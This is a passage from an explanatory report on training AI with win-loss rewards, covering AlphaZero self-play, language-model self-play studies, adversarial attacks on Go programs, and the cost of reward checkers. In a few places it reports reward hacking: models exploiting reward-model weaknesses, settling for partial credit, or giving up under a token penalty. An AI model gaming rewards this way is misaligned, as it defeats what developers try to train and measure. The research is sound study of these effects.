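Random rewards are still a poor way to train. Across twelve versions of the model from the same stage of its development, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. A slightly earlier version gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Information about correctness made improvement far more dependable, though some improvement was possible without it.

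Finally, H(p) is only an upper limit on the information a result carries. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point about human judgements, where an even split may mean only that the judges were not paying attention. A checker that decided by tossing a coin would produce results with one bit of entropy but no information about whether the attempt succeeded. If a checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a result at even odds carries at most 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits.

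### An attempt to measure the gap

The bound applies most directly to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from the question. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes an experiment in which a small neural network had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. One version was trained on the number itself, and another only on whether its guess was right. The last column is log₂ N divided by H(1/N), the ratio expected from the information in a first guess.

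| N | Attempts needed, number shown | Attempts needed, win-loss reward | Measured ratio | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | 64.5 | 82 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | 299.5 | 431 |

The article gives the theoretical advantage at N = 100 as 6.6 because it compares 6.6 bits with one bit per guess. But a guess with a 1% chance of being right carries 0.081 bits, and using that figure brings the predicted advantage much closer to the measured one. An exact match is unlikely, because each guess becomes more informative as the learner rules numbers out.

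The network needed more attempts at every size than blind guessing, which takes N attempts on average. The article also finds that the number of attempts grows as N^0.89 and suggests that the network did slightly better than random search, but the exponent is below 1 because the attempts beyond N are a larger share of the total when N is small.

A third version received a reward for close guesses. Exact distances would let a careful guesser find the number in two or three tries, yet the network needed 7,004 attempts at N = 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 at the larger sizes. This reward carried the most information but produced the slowest learning. According to the article, the network settled into guesses that earned partial credit. A version of the experiment with a language model revealed little because only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, which the article attributes to badly chosen settings.

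### What to calculate before a run

The first step is to estimate the model's success rate on each task by having it attempt the task several times. Even a task with no wins in 32 attempts may have a success rate of up to about 9%, at the 95% confidence level. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tested a procedure that stops sampling each task once its difficulty is clear. This cut the average number of attempts per task from 32 to 20.3 and sorted tasks slightly more accurately, but the trained model's accuracy on new problems changed by less than 0.8 points.

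The success rate p also determines how often a GRPO group contains both wins and losses. With eight attempts per group, only 34% of groups contain both when p is 0.05 or 0.95. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses this frequency to choose tasks.

The sum of H(p) over all attempts is an upper limit for the whole run. If the model attempts each of the 10,000 problems 32 times, and solves half of them 1% of the time, a quarter 50% of the time and a quarter 95% of the time, the average is 0.36 bits per attempt, or about 116,000 bits in total instead of 320,000. The problems with a 50% success rate supply more than two-thirds of the 116,000 bits. The entropy has to be calculated for each problem before averaging, because applying the formula to the overall success rate of 37% would give 0.95 bits per attempt, which is far too high.

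At 10,000 tokens per attempt, this run would generate about 28,000 tokens for each bit. The total number of bits is well below the 3 million parameters of the smallest LoRA in the Thinking Machines experiments, so the developer could reasonably try a small adapter before paying to train the whole network. These success rates describe only the starting model, and the developer has to measure them again as the model improves.

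## Training by self-play on wins and losses

An agent needs harder tasks as it improves. In a two-player game, it can get them by playing against a copy of itself, because the copy improves at the same pace. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the best-known example, AlphaZero, which learned to play chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone.

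### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero uses one neural network with two outputs. Given a position s, the network produces a probability p(a) for each legal move a, and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player about to move. The parameters start out random, so the first games are close to random play. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations from the current position. The share of simulations that start with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
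2. The program draws its move from π and records the position together with π. It does this for both sides.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches z to every recorded position, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.
4. The program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss below, and the next games use the new parameters.

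l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the prediction v towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search probabilities π. The third keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

The simulations in step 1 are selective. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

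Q(s, a) + k · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the earlier simulations that chose move a, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, N(s) is the total for all moves, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search uses the network's v instead of playing out the rest of the game.

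For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, winning 28 and drawing the other 72. In Go, after 21 million training games, it beat a version of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

### One result, four labels

Suppose two copies of an untrained network play the counter game from five counters. The first player takes one, the second takes one, the first takes one again, and the second takes the last two and wins.

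| Counters left | Player to move | Label z | Average label over random games | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First | −1 | +0.125 | +1 |
| 4 | Second | +1 | +0.25 | +1 |
| 3 | First | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | Second | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The game produces four labels. The label for the opening position is misleading because the first player can force a win from five counters but lost this game by opening badly. Over many random games, v converges to the averages in the fourth column, because the average minimises the squared error. These averages are the untrained policy's winning chances from the first section, converted from p to 2p − 1.

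The four labels all follow from one result, so together they carry at most one bit of information. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, calls this a major constraint on AlphaZero, since a whole game yields only one noisy result for training v.

### What the search adds

The search can turn those rough averages into better moves. With five counters left, taking two leaves the opponent with three, which is worth −0.5 to the opponent and therefore +0.5 to the first player. Taking one leaves four, which is worth −0.25 to the first player. A search that looks one move ahead therefore takes two, which is the right opening. In this small game, looking one move ahead at every turn gives perfect play, even though the values came from random games.

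Suppose 700 of the 800 simulations start by taking two. The search probabilities are then 0.875 for taking two and 0.125 for taking one, and the second term of the loss moves p towards them. This happens whichever move the program samples and whoever wins. REINFORCE, by contrast, would make the weak opening more likely whenever the player who chose it won.

AlphaZero therefore learns from much more than the win-loss result. At every position, it also gets a comparison of the available moves, which the search computes from the complete rules of the game and the network's current values. The result z still matters because without it, those values would be tied to winning only in positions where the search can reach the end of the game. But AlphaZero's success is weak evidence of how well a win-loss reward would work in a task where the agent cannot simulate the consequences of its actions.

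The two targets also share limited computing time. Good search probabilities need many simulations per move, which leaves time for fewer of the finished games that good values need. KataGo, the Go program that Wu built, balances the two by running a full search of 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest. It records only the fully searched turns. The average is 225 simulations per turn. Compared with a full search on every turn, the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games but a third fewer search targets.

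### Why the opponent should be equal

A win or loss carries the most information when the odds are even, and playing against a copy of itself keeps an agent's odds close to even throughout training. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. On simple text games, one language model trained against itself and another against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was not updated.

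| Training step | Win rate of the model trained against Gemini | Win rate of the self-play model against its version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

At first, the model that faced Gemini lost every game, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Its scores on reasoning tests later rose, then levelled off below those of the self-play model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model finding patterns in Gemini's play that it could exploit. Lack of information cannot explain the plateau, because a result at 62.5% odds still carries 0.95 bits. An opponent that keeps changing keeps the results uncertain and also makes patterns in its play less useful to exploit.

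Progress is hard to measure from self-play rewards because both players improve together. Evenly matched players each win about half their games, whether they are beginners or champions. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, the average reward over both players is zero however well they play. Developers therefore need another measure of progress. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the best earlier one, and KataGo requires 100 wins out of 200. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated its network continuously.

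Equally skilled players can have unequal odds if the game favours one side. When both players in the counter game move at random, the first player wins 9/16 of the time, so it earns +1/8 on average and the second player earns −1/8. A shared baseline of zero would credit the first player for moving first. Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each game and role, so a win in this game counts as 7/8 for the first player and 9/8 for the second. With plain REINFORCE and no such baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

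### From backgammon to video games

Self-play is much older than AlphaZero. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, in the early 1990s. Its network estimated the chances of each outcome, and Tesauro trained it by moving each estimate towards the estimate made after the next move, and the last estimate towards the actual result. After 1.5 million games against itself, one version lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Backgammon suits this method because the dice lead to varied positions even when both sides follow the same policy. Chess and Go have no dice, so AlphaZero adds random noise to its search.

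*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, opens with AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. In 2017, after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

Modern video games are harder because they last longer and hide part of the state. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) learned the strategy game StarCraft II mainly from an undiscounted reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. It ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained OpenAI Five to maximise its probability of winning the team game Dota 2, but also rewarded events during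 the game, such as collecting resources. To keep the game zero-sum, they subtracted the other team's reward. They report that the extra rewards were important for successful training.

The length of the game helps explain why. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go. At one stage, OpenAI Five's discount had a horizon of 180 seconds, which shrinks a reward 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its value. Even the longest horizon the team used, 840 seconds, leaves only about 4% of that reward, while rewards that come sooner keep more of their value.

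AlphaStar started from a policy that imitated human players, and it received some extra reward for following human build orders. The other program was guided by its designers' knowledge of what helps to win. Because both programs had guidance beyond the result of the game, the contrast between them does not show that one kind of reward is better.

Both teams also had to deal with strategies that cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest version may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, yet none is better overall. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions, which penalises a policy for forgetting how to beat them. This is not enough in the extreme case where the latest version always plays rock and the older opponents are half paper and half scissors. Paper still earns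 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points per game, so the agent switches to paper as before. The incentive to switch disappears only when the opponents' moves are split equally among all three. AlphaStar trained a whole league of agents, some of them only to find weaknesses in others.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019, with 17 of the game's 117 characters available. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether people could find a way to beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that human teams abandoned. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

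### What KataGo gains from looking beyond the result

In Go, the final result depends on which player controls each point of the board. KataGo's network learns to predict the owner of every point and the final score, as well as the winner. Wu gives the example of a player who loses because the network misjudged one corner. The ownership labels show where the mistake was, which the result alone does not, and a full-size board provides 361 of these labels per game.

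To measure the benefit, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days, each with one component missing. The version without the ownership and score targets reached a rating of 1139, compared with 1329 for the full version. A gap of 190 points means the stronger program should score about 75% against the weaker one. The version without the targets needed 1.65 times as much training as the full version to reach 1139. Of the six components Wu removed, these targets had the largest effect.

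The experiment fairly measures what the win-loss result leaves out, because the targets add information without making the program prefer territory for its own sake. As *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains, the ownership predictions only speed up training, and KataGo does not use them to choose moves. But the experiment measures the speed of training, not the final level of play. Leela Zero, which trained on wins and losses, eventually became far stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. KataGo overtook ELF with about a fiftieth of the computation, and the extra targets account for only part of that reduction.

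Wu suggests that whenever an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events, training the network to predict those events should help it learn what caused the outcome. A developer can do this without changing the reward, so it adds no risk of rewarding the wrong thing.

### Learning values without tree search

In September 2026, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, asked whether learning good values requires AlphaZero's search at all. Their method labels a position by looking one move ahead. Writing s′ for the position after move a, and leaving out the discount, the label is

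V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) − V(s′)]

V(s′) has a minus sign because it is the value to the opponent. In the counter game, one can apply this formula to every position at once, starting from values of zero.

| Counters left | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

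Each round carries the wins further back from the end of the game, and three rounds solve it. Because the formula uses the best move, a player's blunder does not make the label wrong. In the sample game, AlphaZero's label for five counters was −1, but this method gives the correct label of +1.

Larger games have too many positions to store in a table, so Boige and colleagues train a neural network on positions from self-play, with 30% of the moves chosen at random. A network that learns from its own estimates can become unstable, but training did not diverge in any of the 20 runs on Connect Four or the 20 runs on 7×7 Hex.

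Perfect solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could compare the learned values with the true values. They trained AlphaZero on the same number of positions, using 32 to 512 simulations per move. The simpler method learned more accurate values than every version of AlphaZero. In direct matches against the 512-simulation version, it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, on a scale where +1 means winning every game. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero evaluated 512.

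In the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-move lookahead lost to MiniZero, an AlphaZero program that ran 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when its search used the new method's values instead of its own. This suggests that search matters more for choosing moves than for learning which positions are good. Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-size Go, where random moves may rarely reach the positions that matter.

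### Self-play for language models

To train a language model on mathematics, people have to collect problems with known answers, but a game between two copies of the model produces its own results. Liu and colleagues used three games: noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple trading game. One model played both sides and received +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. After 400 training steps, they tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

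| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The self-play models did best in every row, although none had seen a mathematics problem during this training. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the base models' larger gain may therefore come from learning to use abilities they already had. Training against a player that moved at random made the model collapse, so the opponent still mattered.

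Three games offer little variety for practice. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new ones. The model fills in the rules of each game, but fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see. A second model then programs the same game from its written description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. This produced 26 new games and, with the three originals, 336 variants.

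The model first imitated games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself, and then learned from the results of playing against itself. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitation on the three original games | 60.6% |
| Imitation on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| Imitation on the generated games | 62.5% |
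| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's baseline | 62.7% |
| The same, then self-play with a new baseline | 64.9% |

Imitation accounted for 17 points of the total gain, and self-play on wins and losses added only 2.4. Across four models, self-play with the new baseline added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The games were not always the best training material. Mistral-Nemo reached 53.7% with imitation on the other reasoning problems, compared with 47.9% for the generated games.

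SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game, but with hundreds of variants, that average may be out of date by the time the model returns to the game. To address this, Li and colleagues have the model play each chosen variant five times. Their new baseline for each result is halfway between the average of the other four and a prediction based on results from similar games. If the other four average −0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is −0.2. They then adjust it for how good each position looks.

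A third approach uses self-play to train a separate expert. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained small AlphaZero-like programs on four board games. They converted the programs' searches into text that compares the chosen move with an alternative and follows each to its consequences. The language model learns from this text, never directly from a win or loss. The text puts into words the training target that AlphaZero gets from its search, which carries more information than the game's result.

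Molfetta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on moves from a program that uses search. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%. A copy trained on moves from a program that follows fixed rules and does no search reached 33.9% and 35%. Most of the improvement therefore did not require search, which added 2.7 points in mathematics and 10 in games. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve in mathematics when trained on moves from either program.

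All three methods depend on games with two opposed sides and rules that determine the winner. Many useful tasks lack one or the other. Essay writing has no opponent, and two copies of a model that judged each other's essays would need some other way to decide the winner. In cooperative tasks, copies can also adopt a convention that nobody else shares. Two cars that train together may both learn to drive on the left and never crash with each other, but this convention would fail in a country where people drive on the right.

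### Weaknesses that self-play does not find

In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect policy would do as well as possible even against the opponent best able to exploit it. Self-play produces very strong policies that still fall short of this. A rare mistake has almost no effect on the average reward. If a weakness decides one self-play game in a million, correcting it raises the success rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. But an opponent who can deliberately create that situation may win nearly every game.

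*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, could be beaten consistently, even though its latest networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. An opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games while KataGo was using enough search to play at a superhuman level. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the approach also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

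The KataGo developers responded by adding positions like those in the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to beat them, and the other replaced the type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples without correcting the underlying mistake. A developer who expects hostile opponents therefore has to train new attackers against the finished policy, because self-play results won't reveal the weakness.

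## Making success cheap to check

A program that learns Go by self-play can score its games with almost no extra work, because the rules determine the winner of every finished game. Few useful tasks have rules like that, so to train a system on mathematics, programming or office work, a developer has to supply a checker and run it on every attempt.

### What a hundred million attempts cost

If generating an attempt costs g and checking it costs c, then N attempts cost

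total = N · (g + c)

N has to be large because each win or loss provides so little information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, based on the training schedule in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The American start-up Reflection AI ran more than 100 million attempts in four weeks to train Beam, an open model, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

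| Cost of one check | 5.3 million attempts | 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents, for a short program | $5,300 | $100,000 |
| 1.25 cents, for a language model that reads 10,000 tokens | $66,000 | $1.25 million |
| $5, for a person's judgement | $26.5 million | $500 million |
| $100, for a laboratory test | $530 million | $10 billion |

The second price is the launch price of Meta's Muse Spark Open model, $1.25 per million input tokens. The others are round figures for illustration. Human judges would also be too slow. At five minutes per judgement, 100 million judgements in four weeks would require about 52,000 people working full time.

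How cheap a check has to be depends on g. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts Beam's reinforcement learning at about 7.1 million GPU-hours, or roughly four minutes of one chip's time per attempt, including the updates to the model. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month for chips of the same type. If the run had used a full month of that compute, each attempt would have cost about $1.50. This is only a rough guide, because Reflection may have trained Beam on other hardware. At that price, a judge that costs $5 per check more than quadruples the bill, while a program that costs 0.1 cents per check adds less than 0.1%. Making the program ten times cheaper would save almost nothing, so the developer should care more about its accuracy.

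Shorter attempts reduce g. Reflection penalised Beam for unnecessary tokens, and its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that doing this naively teaches a model not to solve the task. Suppose a success earns 1 and every 10,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1. A model that needs 10,000 tokens and succeeds 5% of the time averages 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 by trying and about 0 by giving up at once. Antonoglou says Reflection avoided this by running a very large amount of reinforcement learning. Penalising only successful attempts for their tokens would also remove the incentive to give up in this example, since trying would then average 0.05 · 0.9 = 0.045.

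### Kinds of checker

| Checker | Cost and speed per attempt | What someone must prepare | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Negligible, immediate | The rules | Almost none |
| Answer matching | Negligible, immediate | A known answer | Accepts lucky guesses |
| Unit tests | Low, from seconds to many minutes | The tests | Passes faults that no test covers |
| Proof checker | Low, usually seconds to minutes | A formal statement of the theorem | Accepts a valid proof of a badly stated theorem |
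| Reward model | Low, about a second | Thousands of earlier judgements | Misjudges unfamiliar responses |
| Language model with a rubric | Rises with the length of the attempt | The rubric | Accepts persuasive wrong answers |
| Laboratory experiment | High, from hours to years | Equipment and a protocol | Measurement noise |

DeepSeek used several of these methods. For 26,000 mathematics questions, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 or 0. DeepSeek also used 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so random guessing would have been correct between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

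Unit tests take more preparation. For 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites, DeepSeek had one of its language models write programs that generated test inputs. The team discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that exposed known faulty ones. Running tests also takes time. DeepSeek's system ran its checks while the model was generating other attempts, which removed much of the delay. The team still did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's small improvement over DeepSeek's previous model on software engineering to this limited training.

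Mathematical proofs are hard to check, but a proof checker such as Lean can test each step mechanically if the theorem has been translated into Lean's language. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by having Lean check its attempted proofs, and it solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Proof checkers and answer keys also differ in which problems they can handle. The essay *rethinking verifiability* separates tasks that include their own test from tasks that need privileged information to check, such as the answer to a competition question. An answer key exists only if somebody has already solved the problem. A proof checker also works on open problems, as does a program that measures a geometric construction. Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches by guessing and checking, worked on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of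 side length 1.

Language models can judge work that has no exact test, such as a report that must meet ten requirements. The cost rises with the length of the attempt being judged. At Muse Spark Open's launch price, reading a 500,000-token attempt costs 62.5 cents, so judging 100 million such attempts would cost $62.5 million. Laboratory experiments are impractical at this scale, however accurate they are. A developer could run a few thousand experiments and train a network to predict the results, which is also the usual way to need fewer human judgments.

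### A cheap stand-in for an expensive judge

Few people can write the ideal reply to a request for advice, but many can say which of two replies is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers turn such comparisons into a reward. A network gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the model assumes that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

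P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The comparisons therefore rank responses but do not show whether any of them is good enough to count as a win.

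A reward model saves money because it can be reused. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Having people compare them at $5 a pair would have cost $330,000, but the trained model could then score 100 million attempts without further human judgments. DeepSeek avoided that cost by using its own DeepSeek-V3 model as the judge. It collected four verdicts on each pair, placed the responses in random order because judges can favour a position, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score.

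However, the developer must then rely on the network's predictions for responses that no judge has seen. Reinforcement learning makes accurate prediction harder because it pushes the responses towards whatever the network scores highly. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model helps by keeping the responses closer to those that the judges compared.

### What DeepSeek gained from rule-based rewards

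R1-Zero was trained without a reward model. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The model received only questions and rewards during this training, with no worked solutions.

Guo and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding learned rewards. In their experience, models exploit the weaknesses of a reward network during long training runs. Retraining the network to correct this takes a lot of compute and complicates the whole process.

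R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Not all of the improvement came from the reward's information about correctness. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy jumped at once. The base model's training data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the model could already produce some good attempts for the reward to reinforce.

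R1-Zero mixed languages and its reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 in stages that alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The results after each stage help separate the effects of the different rewards.

| Test | After imitating a few thousand examples | After reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | After imitating a broader set of answers | After reinforcement learning with rules and reward models |
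|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The rule-based stage raised the AIME score by 15 points but lowered the score on ArenaHard, where a language model compares the responses, by almost 4. This stage also included a small reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. The last stage added about 17 points on ArenaHard and 25 on AlpacaEval. The team used the reward models for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

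The gain on ArenaHard probably overstates how much more helpful R1 became. DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs that trained the helpfulness model using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the training reward and the test relied on similar judging. The AIME result doesn't have this problem because the correct answer to a competition question doesn't depend on who marks it.

### Checking an attempt and repeating it

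DeepSeek's experience fits a general claim by the AI researcher Jason Wei. In Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily one can verify a solution. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
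- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Checking an essay full of dubious claims takes longer than writing it. A new diet is an extreme case, because anyone can propose one in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years.

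Wei also points out that people can make success easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. DeepSeek's 7,655 programming problems are an example. The preparation costs money once and can then be used to check every later attempt.

Win-loss rewards fail the fifth condition because two successful attempts at a task get the same score. Wei replies that averaging binary results over many examples gives a continuous measure. A developer can use that average to rank two models, but it gives the learner no information about which of two winning attempts was better.

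As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare with. Nobody has measured verifiability on a scale either, so "proportional" can't be taken literally. The R1 results are better evidence for a modest version of the claim, since DeepSeek skipped proofs because it had no reliable way to check them and held back on software engineering because checking was too slow.

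Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a shorter list of requirements. For an AI system to practise a task, the environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many; and rewardable, so that a program can score each one. Efficiency lowers g and an automatic reward lowers c. Resetting is a separate requirement, because without it the developer cannot collect N attempts at all.

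Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that "grindability" matters as much as verifiability. Grindability is the ability to run many parallel attempts in identical copies of a situation. Patel's main example is computer use, where progress had been slower than in coding even though a program can easily verify whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. A thousand agents can each repair their own copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page.

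Repeating a task from the same starting point supplies more attempts and also makes their rewards comparable. GRPO assumes that differences in reward between attempts reflect what the agent did. If two agents try to book the last room in a real hotel with exactly the same actions, the first to book succeeds and the other fails. GRPO then reinforces the actions in one attempt and discourages the same actions in the other. On a simulated booking site that resets before each attempt, both would succeed.

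Patel admits that computer use has other problems, including the shortage of good visual data and the number of tokens video uses, so its slow progress doesn't show how much repetition matters. Agents that write software well may also soon build copies of websites cheaply. The argument that repetition matters is stronger for building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. These have clear results, but each takes months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one decision changed. Developers are betting that skills practised on repeatable tasks will carry over to such work, but Patel leaves open whether they will.

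### How far developers have scaled training on checked results

Where attempts can be repeated and are easy to check, developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Lambert compares the GPU-hours used for each in three models.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
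| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The last ratio is an estimate, because Thinking Machines, which built Inkling, published the length of the pretraining run but not the number of chips. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the actual calculations, because generating attempts uses a chip less fully than pretraining does. Even so, the change in under two years is very large.

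The combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI has also shifted toward post-training, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Lambert reproduces. Pretraining fell from 67% of the total at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates.

Agents that use computers also need isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, to work in. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion of them, including those for tests and experiments, and used up to 883,006 virtual processors at once. For such tasks, running the environment and checking the result may take far more computing power than comparing a math answer with the correct one.

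Developers who spend this much want to predict what they will get. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a formula. They found that the success rate on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

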